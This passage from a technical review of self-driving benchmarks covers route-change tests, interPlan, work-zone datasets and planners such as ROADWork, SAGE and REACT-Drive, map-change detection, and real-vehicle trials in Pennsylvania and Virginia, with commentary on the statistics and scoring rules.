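| No such route exists here | Ignore the command | 73.3% |
| The car is already committed to the old route | Ignore the command | 35.0% |
| The neighbouring lane is available | Change lanes | 0.5% |
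| A sideways manoeuvre is under way | Finish it | 85.5% |

The best network, OneVL, succeeded in 22.5% of the cases where it should have followed the new route immediately. In those cases, average success fell from 15.6% when the decision was least urgent to 3.2% when it was most urgent. StateMLP, which plans from the car's own motion without camera images, beat the average at following new routes, with 15.6%. But it succeeded in only 8.7% of cases where it should have waited or ignored the command, so it was mostly following commands regardless of the situation.

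Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.54 between driving quality on these scenes and a combined score for responding correctly to new routes. The negative correlation reflects a split between networks that use the route command and networks that hardly do. Eight networks with a driving quality above 85 almost never followed a new route, with success rates of 1.8% at most. Among the other 15, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.54, so networks that drove better also tended to respond better to new routes.

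These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rule. TransFuser followed 67.5% of commands in Wu's test but succeeded in only 13.8% of Li's immediate route changes. Short planning horizons also make scoring harder, because a slow car's planned path may end before the turn begins. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) tests commands given 15, 5 and 0 metres from the stop line at real junctions. For this reason, it also reports how often the human driver's own turn falls within each model's planning horizon.

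### Commands the car should refuse

In a system built in stages, a rule-based planner can check a route command against the traffic before acting on it, but an end-to-end network has to learn when to refuse one. Xie and colleagues tested this on 150 CARLA routes by giving an unsafe instruction just as a hazard appeared, such as telling the car to stay in its lane and hold its speed with an obstacle ahead. SimLingo had 66 collisions in its normal mode and 166 when its prompt gave priority to following instructions, while SafeDriveVLA had 38.

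SafeDriveVLA first decides whether to obey, obey cautiously or override the instruction, based partly on a learned forecast of what would happen if it obeyed. Without the forecast, it drove about as safely under unsafe instructions but carried out only 59.8% of harmless ones, compared with 83.0% with the forecast. Training a basic version of the network on five times as much data raised its driving score under unsafe instructions from 70.6 to 79.2, but reduced the share of harmless instructions it carried out from 65.3% to 55.1%.

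A network can also look safe because it ignores commands. In 300 real scenes, Xie and colleagues replaced the original command with a turn that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. Curious-VLA lost the least driving quality, 6.2 points, and they describe it as the most aware of such conflicts. In Li's test, however, the same network succeeded in only 0.6% of cases where it should have followed a new route. AutoVLA, which succeeded in 12.3%, lost 17.5 points under the unsafe commands. How often a network follows commands doesn't fully explain its loss, because ReCogDrive followed new routes more often than AutoVLA but lost only 8.8 points.

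### interPlan

interPlan tests whether a car can reach a new goal in traffic. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built it on nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic. The planners receive the true positions of other road users, so the test excludes errors of perception.

nuPlan's ordinary scenarios demand little of a planner. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes, scores 92 on them. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) likewise notes that basic lane-following is often enough. Hallgarten and colleagues first searched the ordinary scenarios for hard cases and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation faults, eight involved unrealistic behaviour by other cars, and thirteen were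 basic planner errors. None required the car to negotiate a lane change.

They therefore edited the recordings to create 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types:

- Cones close the lane at a construction site.
- Crashed vehicles block the lane.
- Pedestrians step into the road as the car approaches.
- A parked vehicle leaves enough room to squeeze past.
- A parked vehicle forces the car to use the oncoming lane.
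- A new goal requires lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic (three types).

In the lane-change scenarios, some simulated drivers brake as soon as the car starts to enter their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged. The planners were trained on ordinary nuPlan data, without the edited scenes.

The scoring has the form

score = P × weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed, comfort and lane changes completed

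P combines the penalties. It falls to 0 if the car causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle. A car that stops safely halfway therefore scores nothing here, although it scored 50 points in the CARLA example. Missing the goal lane brings a smaller penalty because it lowers only one part of the average.

| Planner | Ordinary scenarios | interPlan | Construction | Crash site | Pedestrians | Squeeze past | Overtake | Lane changes: light / medium / heavy traffic |
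|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 29 / 0 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 / 16 / 44 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 20 / 21 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 29 / 29 / 26 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 40 / 36 / 34 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 / 61 / 61 |
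| IDM+MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 71 / 21 / 70 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 / 62 / 62 |

PDM-Closed was the best existing planner overall, but its score fell from 92 to 42, and to 18 at construction sites. It can shift sideways within its lane, which is enough to get around a parked car but rarely a closed lane. At a crash site, it stopped behind the wrecked vehicles and stayed there.

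The lane-change scenarios show most clearly how a planner can be safe but unable to navigate. The next table combines the results from all 30 and includes the researchers' own hybrid planner.

| Planner | Reached the goal lane | No collision | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 0% | 100% | 62 |
| IDM | 0% | 100% | 61 |
| IDM+MOBIL | 52% | 80% | 54 |
| PDM-Open | 40% | 43% | 28 |
| DTPP | 33% | 93% | 37 |
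| GameFormer | 30% | 87% | 14 |
| Urban Driver | 30% | 47% | 10 |
| GC-PGP | 17% | 67% | 26 |
| Hybrid planner with Llama-7B | 43% | 87% | 70 |

PDM-Closed never collided and never reached the goal lane, but it averaged 62 points. IDM+MOBIL reached the lane about half the time but scored lower because it collided in a fifth of its drives. On a single trip, missing the lane is much less serious than colliding, since a car that passes its exit can take the next one. PDM-Closed would miss the next exit too if that also required a lane change, but the scenario ends too early to show this.

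With only ten scenarios of each type, the individual scores are imprecise. PDM-Closed's 9 points for overtaking came from a single successful drive, so its 18 at construction sites probably represents two successes and eight failures. If the ten sites were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The paper's text calls PDM-Closed the best existing planner at construction sites, although IDM+MOBIL scores 21 in the paper's table. That three-point difference is too small to rank the two planners. Zero collisions in 30 drives is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about one in ten. PDM-Closed's failure to reach the goal lane is more certain, because it cannot change lanes.

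The hybrid planner uses a language model to choose a behaviour, such as merging left or overtaking, once a second. It calculates the path with PDM-Closed's method. It scored 53 overall with Llama-7B, a small open model, 48 with the larger Llama-13B and 40 with GPT-3.5. It often got stuck behind the obstacle after switching back and forth between overtaking and waiting.

### Later results on interPlan

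*RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a score of 74 for a planner that combines rules with a language model. Unlike PDM-Closed's rules, this planner's rules allow lane changes and steer towards the goal. The score is a large improvement, but an average of 74 could still include a complete failure on one type of scenario, since seven types at 85 and one at zero would also average about 74.

More data from ordinary driving seems to help much less. *SAH-Drive* (2025) notes that STR2, a planner scaled up in both size and training data, led on nuPlan's ordinary scenarios but only slightly beat PDM-Closed on interPlan. The paper attributes the small lead on interPlan to the lack of rare situations in nuPlan's data.

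Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a set of 335 scenarios. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) builds another variant, InterPlan-LongTail, and reports results on it separately from the official scores.

### Detours and changes during a trip

When a road is closed, a car has to choose another route and then drive it. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately. *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) excludes routes with road segments affected by an incident, then chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares several rerouting methods in a traffic simulator by travel time, emissions and distance. Both treat rerouting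 as a choice among roads on a network, and neither tests whether a car's cameras and steering work well enough to drive the detour.

A route planner also needs to keep a record of closed streets. Otherwise, when a car turns back from a closure, the planner may send it to the same street again. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (2025) studies such loops. It also points out that if every car independently picks the same detour, that road becomes the next bottleneck.

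The work-zone driving tests that Sahu and colleagues built in the CARLA simulator include detours, but every system receives a left, right or straight command based on the goal. The tests therefore show whether a car can drive a detour, but not whether it can find one.

*UrbanGround* (2026) tests a simulated pedestrian agent that learns partway through a trip that a road has closed. The agent must check the map, plan a new route and reach the destination without crossing the closure. Because the agent is not a car, the test doesn't involve lanes, traffic gaps or stopping distances.

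A limited search of research papers, but not company reports or news, found no closed-loop driving test in which the destination changes during a trip. The closest match is Li's test, which changes the next turn in a recorded scene and examines the following four seconds of the planned path. It can show that a network responds badly to a late change, but not whether the car would recover from a missed turn and reach the new address.

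## Datasets of drives through work zones, and of maps that no longer match the road

A detour usually takes a car along lanes that its map describes correctly, but in a work zone the map and the paint on the road may both be wrong. The car then has to work out the current layout from cones, signs and workers. Fail2Drive tested this with a handful of altered construction sites in a simulator, but real sites vary far more. Most of the evidence about real sites comes from videos of human drivers, which show where a person drove, not what a driving system would have done.

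### What a car has to work out

The car has to recognise that it has entered a work zone. A single cone is poor evidence, because it may be in a parking lot. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) defines a work zone as activity on the road, marked out by particular objects and people, that changes the road network and therefore the traffic rules.

A self-driving car in a work zone has to decide which markings still apply, since painted lanes may run straight through the closed area. Sahu and colleagues describe their earlier system, which switched between following the map, the lane markings and the edge of the work zone. The car could steer safely only if it had picked the right mode.

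Temporary signs and arrow boards (trailers with lights that form an arrow) show some of the changes. A sign may apply only to pedestrians or delivery vehicles, or make sense only with another sign. The instructions can also change while the car waits. In one ROADWork video, a worker holds up a STOP sign and turns it to SLOW once a truck has passed.

Finally, the car has to find a path it can drive through. Some methods group nearby cones and draw one outline around them. Sahu and colleagues point out that if the outline includes cones from both sides of the road, an open corridor looks blocked. Driverless taxis in service have made the opposite mistake, treating a gap between two cones as a way through.

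### Work zones in 18 cities

General driving datasets contain few work zones. nuScenes, one of the best known, has only 19 drives through them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assembled ROADWork, with 7,416 labelled images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities. They took about a third of the images themselves in Pittsburgh with a phone, and selected the rest from videos recorded for road inspection. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather.

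The table compares general-purpose models with versions that use ROADWork's labels.

| Task | What the number measures | General-purpose model | With ROADWork data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 15 kinds of work-zone object | Average precision, from 0 to 100 | 4.2 | 30.4 |
| Telling temporary signs apart by their pictures | Average precision, from 0 to 100 | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Reading the text on signs | Similarity to the true text (100 is identical) | 65.4 | 79.6 |
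| Describing the scene | Agreement with a person's description on objects and their relations, from 0 to 100 | 9.9 | 46.6 |
| Finding work zones in BDD100K, another driving dataset | Images found, and the share that were correct | 32 (52.4%) | 411 (84.9%) |
| Predicting the path | Share of paths within 0.5° of the driven one, as seen from the camera | 67.2% | 75.3% |

The general-purpose detectors, Detic and OpenSeeD, missed most work-zone objects, even though they can search an image for any object a user names. Training on ROADWork helped a great deal, but average precision was still 30.4, which means many objects were missed or badly outlined. The score rises to 48.2 if rough outlines count as correct.

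When they searched BDD100K, the researchers counted an image as a work zone if it had at least three work-zone objects, of at least two kinds, covering at least a tenth of the picture. The trained detector found almost 13 times as many such images as Detic and was right more often. Nobody had labelled all the work zones in BDD100K, so the result doesn't show how many the detector missed, and missing a work zone is a more serious error for a car than detecting one that isn't there.

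The researchers used their detector to cut out each sign, then enlarged it and gave it to the model that reads signs, which they didn't retrain. For signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, this raised the share of words read correctly from 13% to 35% at best, so a car would still fail to read most words on distant signs.

The scene descriptions improved most, but the trained model still mentioned objects that weren't there. Giving it a list of detected objects reduced these errors and raised its score from 42.7 to 46.6. A perfect list raised it to 49.9.

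A detector trained in one city also does worse in others, because cities use different markers. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on labelled images from one city and adapted it to the rest with unlabelled images. It scored 5.4 points lower on cones and 20.7 points lower on vertical panels (upright markers with diagonal stripes) than a detector trained on labels from all the cities. A company that expands to a new city may therefore have to label images of work zones there, even if its cars already handle work zones well where they currently drive.

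### How the researchers recovered driven paths

The inspection videos came from a phone behind the windscreen, with only rough GPS positions. Ghosh and colleagues worked out the path the car had driven.

1. They took a 30-second clip around each labelled image and kept five frames per second.
2. Software called COLMAP compared the frames and calculated where the camera had been at each moment.
3. GPS positions converted the result to metres, and a flat surface fitted to the road gave the ground level.
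4. The researchers projected the camera positions down onto the road, then drew the resulting path into the original image.

They divided each path into 20 equally spaced points. A prediction network called YNet received the image and the first five points, and had to predict the other 15, including the end point, or "goal". The points have no times attached, so the test doesn't measure speed. A network could predict the right path past a worker with a STOP sign without predicting that the car would stop.

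Both versions of YNet in the comparison were trained on ROADWork's paths. In one, the software that labels the parts of the image was trained on Cityscapes, a dataset without work-zone labels; in the other, it was trained on ROADWork. The gain from 67.2% to 75.3% therefore came from recognising work-zone objects, not from seeing more drives through work zones. The share of goals within half a degree rose from 43.7% to 53.6%. Half a degree is about 26 centimetres sideways at a distance of 30 metres.

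YNet's failures matter more than its average performance. It sometimes placed its goal on the vehicle ahead, regardless of the rest of the scene, and it failed in heavily blocked work zones. In one sequence, it predicted a path that would have hit work-zone objects and corrected it only when the car was closer.

A driven path proves that one route was passable, but it doesn't show which other routes were or how close the driver came to the cones.

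### A low error can hide a path through the cones

Suppose a driver passes a row of cones with the centre of the car 1.5 metres from them. If the car is 2.14 metres wide, its side clears the cones by 0.43 metres. Two driving systems each propose a path of 15 points:

- **Path A** matches the driver's path at 12 points but is 0.8 metres closer to the cones at the other three.
- **Path B** is 0.8 metres further from the cones at all 15 points, with free road on that side.

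| Path | Average displacement error | Final displacement error | Distance from the car's side to the cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 0.8 / 15 = 0.16 m | 0 m | −0.37 m (hits the cones) |
| B | 15 × 0.8 / 15 = 0.80 m | 0.80 m | 1.23 m |

Path A has a fifth of path B's average error and ends in exactly the right place, but it goes through the cones.

*SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports overlaps of this size in real ROADWork scenes. One predicted path would have put the side of the car 0.48 metres into a tubular marker, and another 0.36 metres into a drum. Errors this small can pass a lane-level test, because a common tolerance for staying in lane is 1.83 metres, half the width of a 12-foot lane.

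The same problem appears in averages. LightEMMA had the smallest average sideways error of all the systems the researchers compared, at 0.104 metres over roughly the nearest 30 metres, yet 5.08% of its paths hit an object, entered the work space or crossed a line of cones. The researchers' own system, SAGE, had a slightly larger error of 0.108 metres, but only 1.73% of its paths failed in these ways.

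Another difficulty is that the same error in pixels is a larger distance on the road further from the camera. With the focal length that Liu and colleagues use for ROADWork's camera, a sideways error of 10 pixels is about 5 centimetres at 10 metres and 15 centimetres at 30 metres.

### Planning failures of vision-language models

Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested how well six vision-language models plan paths through ROADWork scenes. A path failed if its average error exceeded 50 pixels and its final error exceeded 100 pixels. A scenario failed if more than half of its paths failed. GPT-4o failed in 70% of scenarios and SimLingo, the worst of the six, in 82%.

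This rule measures distance from the human driver's path, and a large distance isn't always dangerous. Averaged over the kinds of failure in the table below, GPT-4o's final error was 269 pixels and SimLingo's was 492, but about 11% of GPT-4o's paths collided with something, compared with about 3% of SimLingo's. SimLingo may have planned paths that were short or far from the cones. Liu and colleagues warn that such paths can score well on safety checks, and recommend reading distance and safety measures together.

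To find out what the failures had in common, Liao and colleagues turned each failed scene into a diagram of objects and their positions relative to the car. Software grouped similar diagrams into ten clusters, which the researchers checked by hand and reduced to eight patterns. They then built REACT-Drive to correct these failures.

REACT-Drive prepares its corrections in advance. For each known failure, a vision-language model receives the image and the human driver's path, and fills in a set of rules, such as which side to pass on and whether to return to the original lane. It also writes a short program that marks part of the road as closed and picks a destination point. If that point is too far from the road or from the human driver's end point, the vision-language model tries again. On the road, REACT-Drive would look for a similar past failure and run the stored program, which takes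 0.58 seconds. If it finds no close match, the ordinary driving model plans the path.

The table gives the average of the six original models, followed by REACT-Drive's result.

| Failure pattern | Correct response | Final error in pixels | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many drums or cones on the sidewalk | Keep to the lane | 318 → 122 | 14% → 0% |
| Dead end | Turn away from the work zone | 550 → 110 | 8% → 2% |
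| Large work vehicles | Go around, then keep to the lane | 238 → 118 | 12% → 0% |
| Borrowing another lane | Go around, then return to the original lane | 326 → 38 | 12% → 17% |
| Lane shift across the work zone | Cross, then return to the centre line | 392 → 146 | 6% → 3% |
| Overreaction to signs | Follow the sign, then return to the centre line | 308 → 83 | 6% → 0% |
| Accelerating out of the work zone | Follow the car ahead | 329 → 69 | 7% → 0% |
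| Turning through the work zone | Cross, then keep to the lane | 514 → 127 | 8% → 12% |

REACT-Drive came closest to the human driver's path when the car had to borrow another lane, but it also had its highest collision rate there. Liao and colleagues explain that a correct path may have to pass close to work-zone objects. This is plausible, because Liu and colleagues found that the human drivers' paths failed similar checks in 220 of 2,306 ROADWork scenes. So neither the displacement error nor the collision rate can establish whether these paths were safe.

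Across all eight patterns, REACT-Drive's average displacement error was 55 pixels, compared with 208 for Qwen2.5-VL after fine-tuning (further training) on ROADWork. This gap overstates REACT-Drive's advantage, because fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-VL worse. The original model's errors average about 146 pixels, and other researchers have fine-tuned similar models on the same dataset with much better results. It is also unclear which model produced REACT-Drive's figures, because Liao and colleagues list the same averages under Qwen2.5-VL in one table and under GPT-4o in another, where Qwen2.5-VL has an error of 86 pixels.

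The method depends on having a similar failure in its library. When the researchers excluded turns through work zones from the library, the final error on those turns rose from 127 pixels to 275.

Liao and colleagues tested REACT-Drive on 100 images they collected at 15 real work zones, and two of the researchers drew the correct path on each image. REACT-Drive's final error was 106 pixels, and the other models' errors ranged from 225 to 272. None of its paths collided, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. With only 100 images, however, zero collisions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the test can't show that REACT-Drive is safer than the best of the other models. REACT-Drive did not drive a vehicle, although the paper's abstract mentions experiments with a real vehicle in 15 work-zone scenarios. The researchers say they did not deploy it on one because testing it in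 work zones would be extremely dangerous.

### Datasets and planners from 2026

Newer work adds more training methods, simulated data and recordings of people driving in a simulator. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to explain its path. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (Zhang, Ergan and colleagues, 2026) presents WZDRIVE-DATA, collected from 33 people in a driving simulator.

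| Work | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkDrive, Jiang and colleagues | **Real:** ROADWork, 2,032 test images from 110 clips | Average displacement error; collision rate | 12.10 → 10.68 pixels; 14.66% → 7.03% |
| SAGE, Liu and colleagues | **Real:** ROADWork, 2,306 test scenes | Average displacement error; paths that hit an object, enter the work space or cross the cones | 12.85 → 11.79 pixels; 2.73% → 1.73% |
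| WZPlanner, Sahu and colleagues | **Simulated:** 149,478 CARLA images for training and open-loop tests; 211 closed-loop routes | Driving score; success rate | 64.4, against 59.3 for SimLingo; 34.3%, against 37.4% |
| WZPlanner, Sahu and colleagues | **Real:** 5,178 images | F1 score for work-zone edges and for paths, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 for edges; 0.99 for paths |
| WZDRIVE-DATA, Zhang and colleagues | **Simulator with human drivers:** 1,183 passages, about 3.7 hours | Average error of the best of six predicted paths | 1.09 metres |

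The pixel errors for WorkDrive and SAGE aren't comparable with REACT-Drive's 55, though they are far lower. In the SAGE tests, each system received the first five points of the driven path, starting where the camera took the image. Just extending those points at a constant speed and direction gives an average error of 21.5 pixels. The collision rates are also defined differently. Liu and colleagues count a collision only if the car overlaps an object by more than 0.3 metres, and they leave out scenes in which the human driver's own path failed their checks.

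**WorkDrive.** Jiang and colleagues argue that vision-language models detect cones but base their decisions on familiar things such as traffic lights. They used separate software to list the objects in each scene, then had a large model use the list to explain the human driver's decision. They trained a smaller model to produce an explanation, a manoeuvre such as "steer left", and a path. Finally, they trained it by trial and error, giving a full reward if the path curved the way the stated manoeuvre implied, half if only the direction matched, and nothing otherwise.

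The reward does not account for cones, so a model that announced "go straight" and drove straight into a barrier would receive the full reward. Even so, this last stage cut the collision rate from 11.49% to 7.03%, perhaps because it removed paths that contradicted a sound decision. The average error fell only from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels.

At an earlier stage of the same study, choosing a version of the model by displacement error alone would have favored the one that collided more often. With explanations written by GPT-5.2, the model had an average error of 11.01 pixels and a collision rate of 11.49%. With explanations by the open model Qwen3-VL, its average error was 11.58 pixels and its collision rate was 8.39%. All the cities appear in both the training and the test clips, so the results don't cover a move to a new city.

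**SAGE.** Liu and colleagues found that choosing a path was harder than drawing one. Their geometric software drew 120 candidate paths per scene, and in 87% of scenes at least one was within 10 pixels of the human driver's. The best candidate had an average error of 6.04 pixels, but the one the software ranked first had an error of 12.85. SAGE therefore uses a vision-language model to help with the choice:

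combined rank = 0.7 × geometric rank + 0.3 × rank by closeness to the language model's path

Finally, SAGE checks the chosen path against three rules that the researchers derived from the US manual on traffic control devices: the path must not enter the work space, cross the line of cones or end on the side that the language model identified as hazardous. If the path fails, SAGE looks for a similar candidate that passes.

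In most scenes, the car could carry on as before, so the useful test is the 137 scenes in which doing so would have broken a safety rule. In those scenes, SAGE lowered the rate of choosing an unsafe path from 34.3% (47 scenes) to 24.1% (33 scenes).

These results also assume that the language model produces a path instantly. In practice it takes about three seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour covers 41 metres. The geometric software doesn't wait for the language model, so the car always has a path, but that path doesn't always use the model's output.

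**WZPlanner** is the only planner in the table with closed-loop results. Over 211 routes, its lidar version had 47 collisions and covered 87% of the average route, compared with 71 collisions and 74% for SimLingo, but SimLingo completed slightly more routes successfully. Both failed on more than 60% of routes, much worse than the low displacement errors on ROADWork would suggest.

WZPlanner also predicts where the work zone's edges are. The F1 score combines the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. A predicted edge counts as correct if it lies within 0.5 metres of the true edge on average. The score was 0.72 in familiar simulated towns but only 0.16 in unfamiliar ones. On real images, Sahu and colleagues trained WZPlanner on three scenarios and tested it on a fourth. The predicted paths scored 0.99 there, but the edges scored only 0.55 with lidar and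 0.51 without. WZPlanner could predict the driven path without reliably locating the cones beside it. That may be enough on an easy site, but it gives the car little information for choosing another path if the driver's usual one is blocked.

**WZDRIVE-DATA** contains simulator recordings with the exact positions and times that ROADWork lacks. Each of the 33 participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through six versions of the work zones in random order: a standard lane closure, and versions with no warning sign, rain, a curve, darkness or trucks. On some passes, another person wearing a virtual-reality headset played a road worker and put out cones as the car approached.

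The prediction model receives two seconds of driving and predicts the next five. Its error of 1.09 metres is 7.18% below that of the best existing model, but this figure measures only the most accurate of six predictions, and a car would have to pick one in advance. The model also uses the driver's steering, pedal and eye movements, so it is better suited to warning a human driver than to planning for a driverless car. The drivers were all aged 18 to 34. The basic site had only 8 metres of cones, and its warning sign stood 8 metres before the first one, a distance a car covers in 0.6 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

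Real recordings may soon support closed-loop tests as well. Zhang and colleagues point to Dash2Sim, which rebuilds dashcam videos as three-dimensional scenes and includes a closed-loop test based on ROADWork.

### Comparing a stored map with the road

A car that relies on a high-definition map must detect when the map is out of date. It works out its own position, then draws the stored lanes and crosswalks where they should appear in the camera image. A neural network compares this drawing with the real image and estimates whether they agree. Because a passing truck can briefly hide a lane marking, the car should combine several frames before it stops relying on that part of the map.

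John Lambert and James Hays introduced the first dataset for detecting when a map no longer matches the road in *Trust, but Verify* (2021), with maps and drives from six North American cities. Real changes are rare, so they created training examples by altering the map, for example by deleting a crosswalk, and leaving the camera images unchanged. Networks trained on these false maps could also detect real changes. Lambert and Hays tried comparing the map with the images both from the driver's viewpoint and from above.

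The rarity of road changes is still a problem once the car is on the road. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 stretches of road have changed, and that a detector catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged stretches. It would find nine real changes and raise about 100 false alarms. If the car slowed down or requested help at every alarm, more than nine in ten of those responses would be unnecessary. A fleet can reduce false alarms by waiting for several cars to report the same change, but that doesn't help the first car to reach a new closure.

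Comparing only permanent features with the map can miss a lane closure. When a crew closes a lane with cones, the old paint often stays in place and still matches the map, so the car would find no mismatch in the markings even though it is no longer allowed to use the lane. It also needs to detect the cones and give them priority over both the paint and the map. WZPlanner predicts the work zone's edges directly from the sensors, so it needs no map at this step, but its low edge scores show how hard this prediction is.

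### Closures that road authorities publish

Road authorities often know about a closure before any car reaches it. The Work Zone Data Exchange, a format from the US Department of Transportation, lets them publish closures for software to read. An entry gives the location and times of the work and the status of each lane, such as closed, shifted to the left or merging to the right. A route planner can use this to avoid a closed road, and a car that has to drive through the work zone can prepare to change lanes.

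The format is much less useful for steering. As Liu and colleagues point out, an instruction such as "shift left" doesn't specify where the shift begins, how far it goes or what shape it takes. Those details depend on where the crew puts the cones. The format is also voluntary, and a feed can't include a closure that nobody has reported.

An entry can also go out of date during the day, because crews move cones as the work progresses. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a disagreement between the feed and the car's sensor data as a sign that the layout has changed. They also mention radio transmitters mounted on cones, which could let roadside equipment measure the layout and send it to approaching cars. Until such measurements are common, a car that receives a correct closure notice still needs its own sensors to navigate past the cones.

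## Trials with real vehicles and reviews of filmed drives

Only tests with a real car can show whether its sensors cope with real cones, worn paint and darkness, and whether its software is fast enough. CARLA benchmarks normally pause the simulated world while a driving network computes, so timing is easy to overlook. Sahu and colleagues found that SimLingo, one of the networks in their work-zone tests, took 727 milliseconds per decision on a single graphics card. A car at 30 miles per hour travels almost 10 metres in that time. Their own network took about 10 milliseconds.

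The REACT-Drive team considered testing their system in a real work zone too dangerous. Teams that do run trials with real vehicles protect people by using closed roads, staged layouts and a human driver ready to take over, but each precaution removes some of the difficulty of a real work zone.

### Pennsylvania's work-zone demonstration

The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) received $8.4 million in federal money to test whether three aids let automated cars drive safely through work zones. The aids are radio messages from roadside units, work-zone objects and workers' vests; coatings that make markings and objects more visible to the car's sensors; and a high-definition map of the temporary layout. Carnegie Mellon University supplied the car, and Penn State supplied the test track and a van that maps each site.

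PennDOT's draft *Deployment Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (2022) lists 19 work-zone layouts, 17 from the state's standards and two from the Pennsylvania Turnpike's. They include a signed detour, a shift into the opposing lane, work beside a freeway ramp, and a moving closure that advances at least 100 feet every 15 minutes.

Like Fail2Drive, the design compares runs that differ in one factor. In the plan's example, engineers would test each layout with and without the map, with and without the radio messages, with and without the coatings, and by day and by night. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations per layout, or 304 runs in all. Engineers could estimate the map's effect by comparing the 152 runs with it to the 152 without it, since the other factors would be balanced between the two groups. However, only a large effect would be clear. If the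 car failed on 10% of runs without the map and 5% with it, engineers would expect about 15 failures without the map and 8 with it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

PennDOT's list of possible factors also includes traffic levels and the positions of workers, but not rain or snow. The stated goal is to match attentive human drivers, but the combinations vary only the help the car receives, so they provide no human score for comparison.

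The design would give the car a fresh, correct map. Before a run, the van would map the site, and engineers would correct any unacceptable difference from the intended layout. Afterwards the van would map the site again, and if many barrels had moved to the wrong places, the team would repeat the process. A careful experiment needs these checks, but they limit what the trial can test. It could show how much such a map helps, but not what the car does when a crew has moved the cones since the van mapped the site.

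### What the team has driven and published

By February 2024, the team had tested 16 layouts in simulation and on the track. It was preparing to drive, with a safety driver on board, in live work zones on a conventional road and a freeway, and in a mobile work zone. This account comes from U.S. DOT's *Automated Driving System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024), the notes of a meeting between research teams and road authorities. U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes two of the track scenarios, a closure that required a two-lane shift and a stretch of road where a traffic signal controlled traffic sharing the road in both directions. The team ran each scenario with and without radio messages, but the description gives no results.

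As of December 2026, the project's public pages still had no figures for any of the three factors. PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* describes road tests that the team "will conduct". Penn State's *Introduction to the Project*, last updated in January 2025, has only "To be added" under both publications and data.

The most useful finding so far is informal. At the 2024 meeting, the Penn State researchers reported that the team had been unable to rely on work-zone signs, particularly at night and in bad weather, and had depended more on the map and radio messages. This suggests that mapping and connectivity will help, but without counts we can't tell by how much. A car in ordinary service, however, has such a map only if someone has recently surveyed the site.

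### The Carnegie Mellon framework

*Towards the Safe Operation of Autonomous Vehicles in Work Zones* (Sahu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes driving on public roads as well as on the track. The researchers, who include the leaders of the Carnegie Mellon and Penn State teams, sort work zones into types and analyse what each requires of the car's perception, route, behaviour and path. They also study how distance and speed affect the car's confidence that it has detected a work zone. This is especially important on freeways, where a car at 60 miles per hour covers 27 metres a second.

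The framework switches between modes by explicit rules, so engineers can trace a wrong path to the rule that produced it. However, the group later acknowledged that hand-written rules may not cover unusual layouts.

The team tested its methods on more than 20 layouts specified by PennDOT, in simulation, on the track and on public roads. The paper's abstract cites video demonstrations as evidence that safe navigation is feasible, but doesn't give the number of attempts or takeovers. A video shows only that the car managed a layout once, so 20 successful videos could come from 20 attempts or from 60.

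The group's recordings provide measurements of perception and predicted paths only. *Workzone3D* contains camera and lidar data that an automated car collected in work zones. Sahu and colleagues further trained an early version of their network on 90% of 5,178 of these frames and tested it on the other 10%. It detected 82% of the true work-zone edges, but only 30% of the edges it predicted were correct to within half a metre. The test was easy because the researchers split the frames at random, so nearly identical frames from one drive could appear in both the training and test data. If a planner treated every predicted edge as a barrier, the car might stop where the road was open.

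### A staged incident in Virginia

Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute staged a traffic incident on a closed section of the I-395 express lanes. The automated car had to follow a path of cones and obey a worker holding a sign. The worker's vest broadcast a radio message identifying the wearer as a flagger, which helped the car find the right person and read the sign.

The car did not read the sign consistently, so the researchers fitted the pole with a motion sensor to help the car distinguish "slow" from "stop", and added the sensor's data to the radio message. Lighting and the time of day also made a difference. Tests in a simulator with clean, evenly lit signs could easily have missed both problems.

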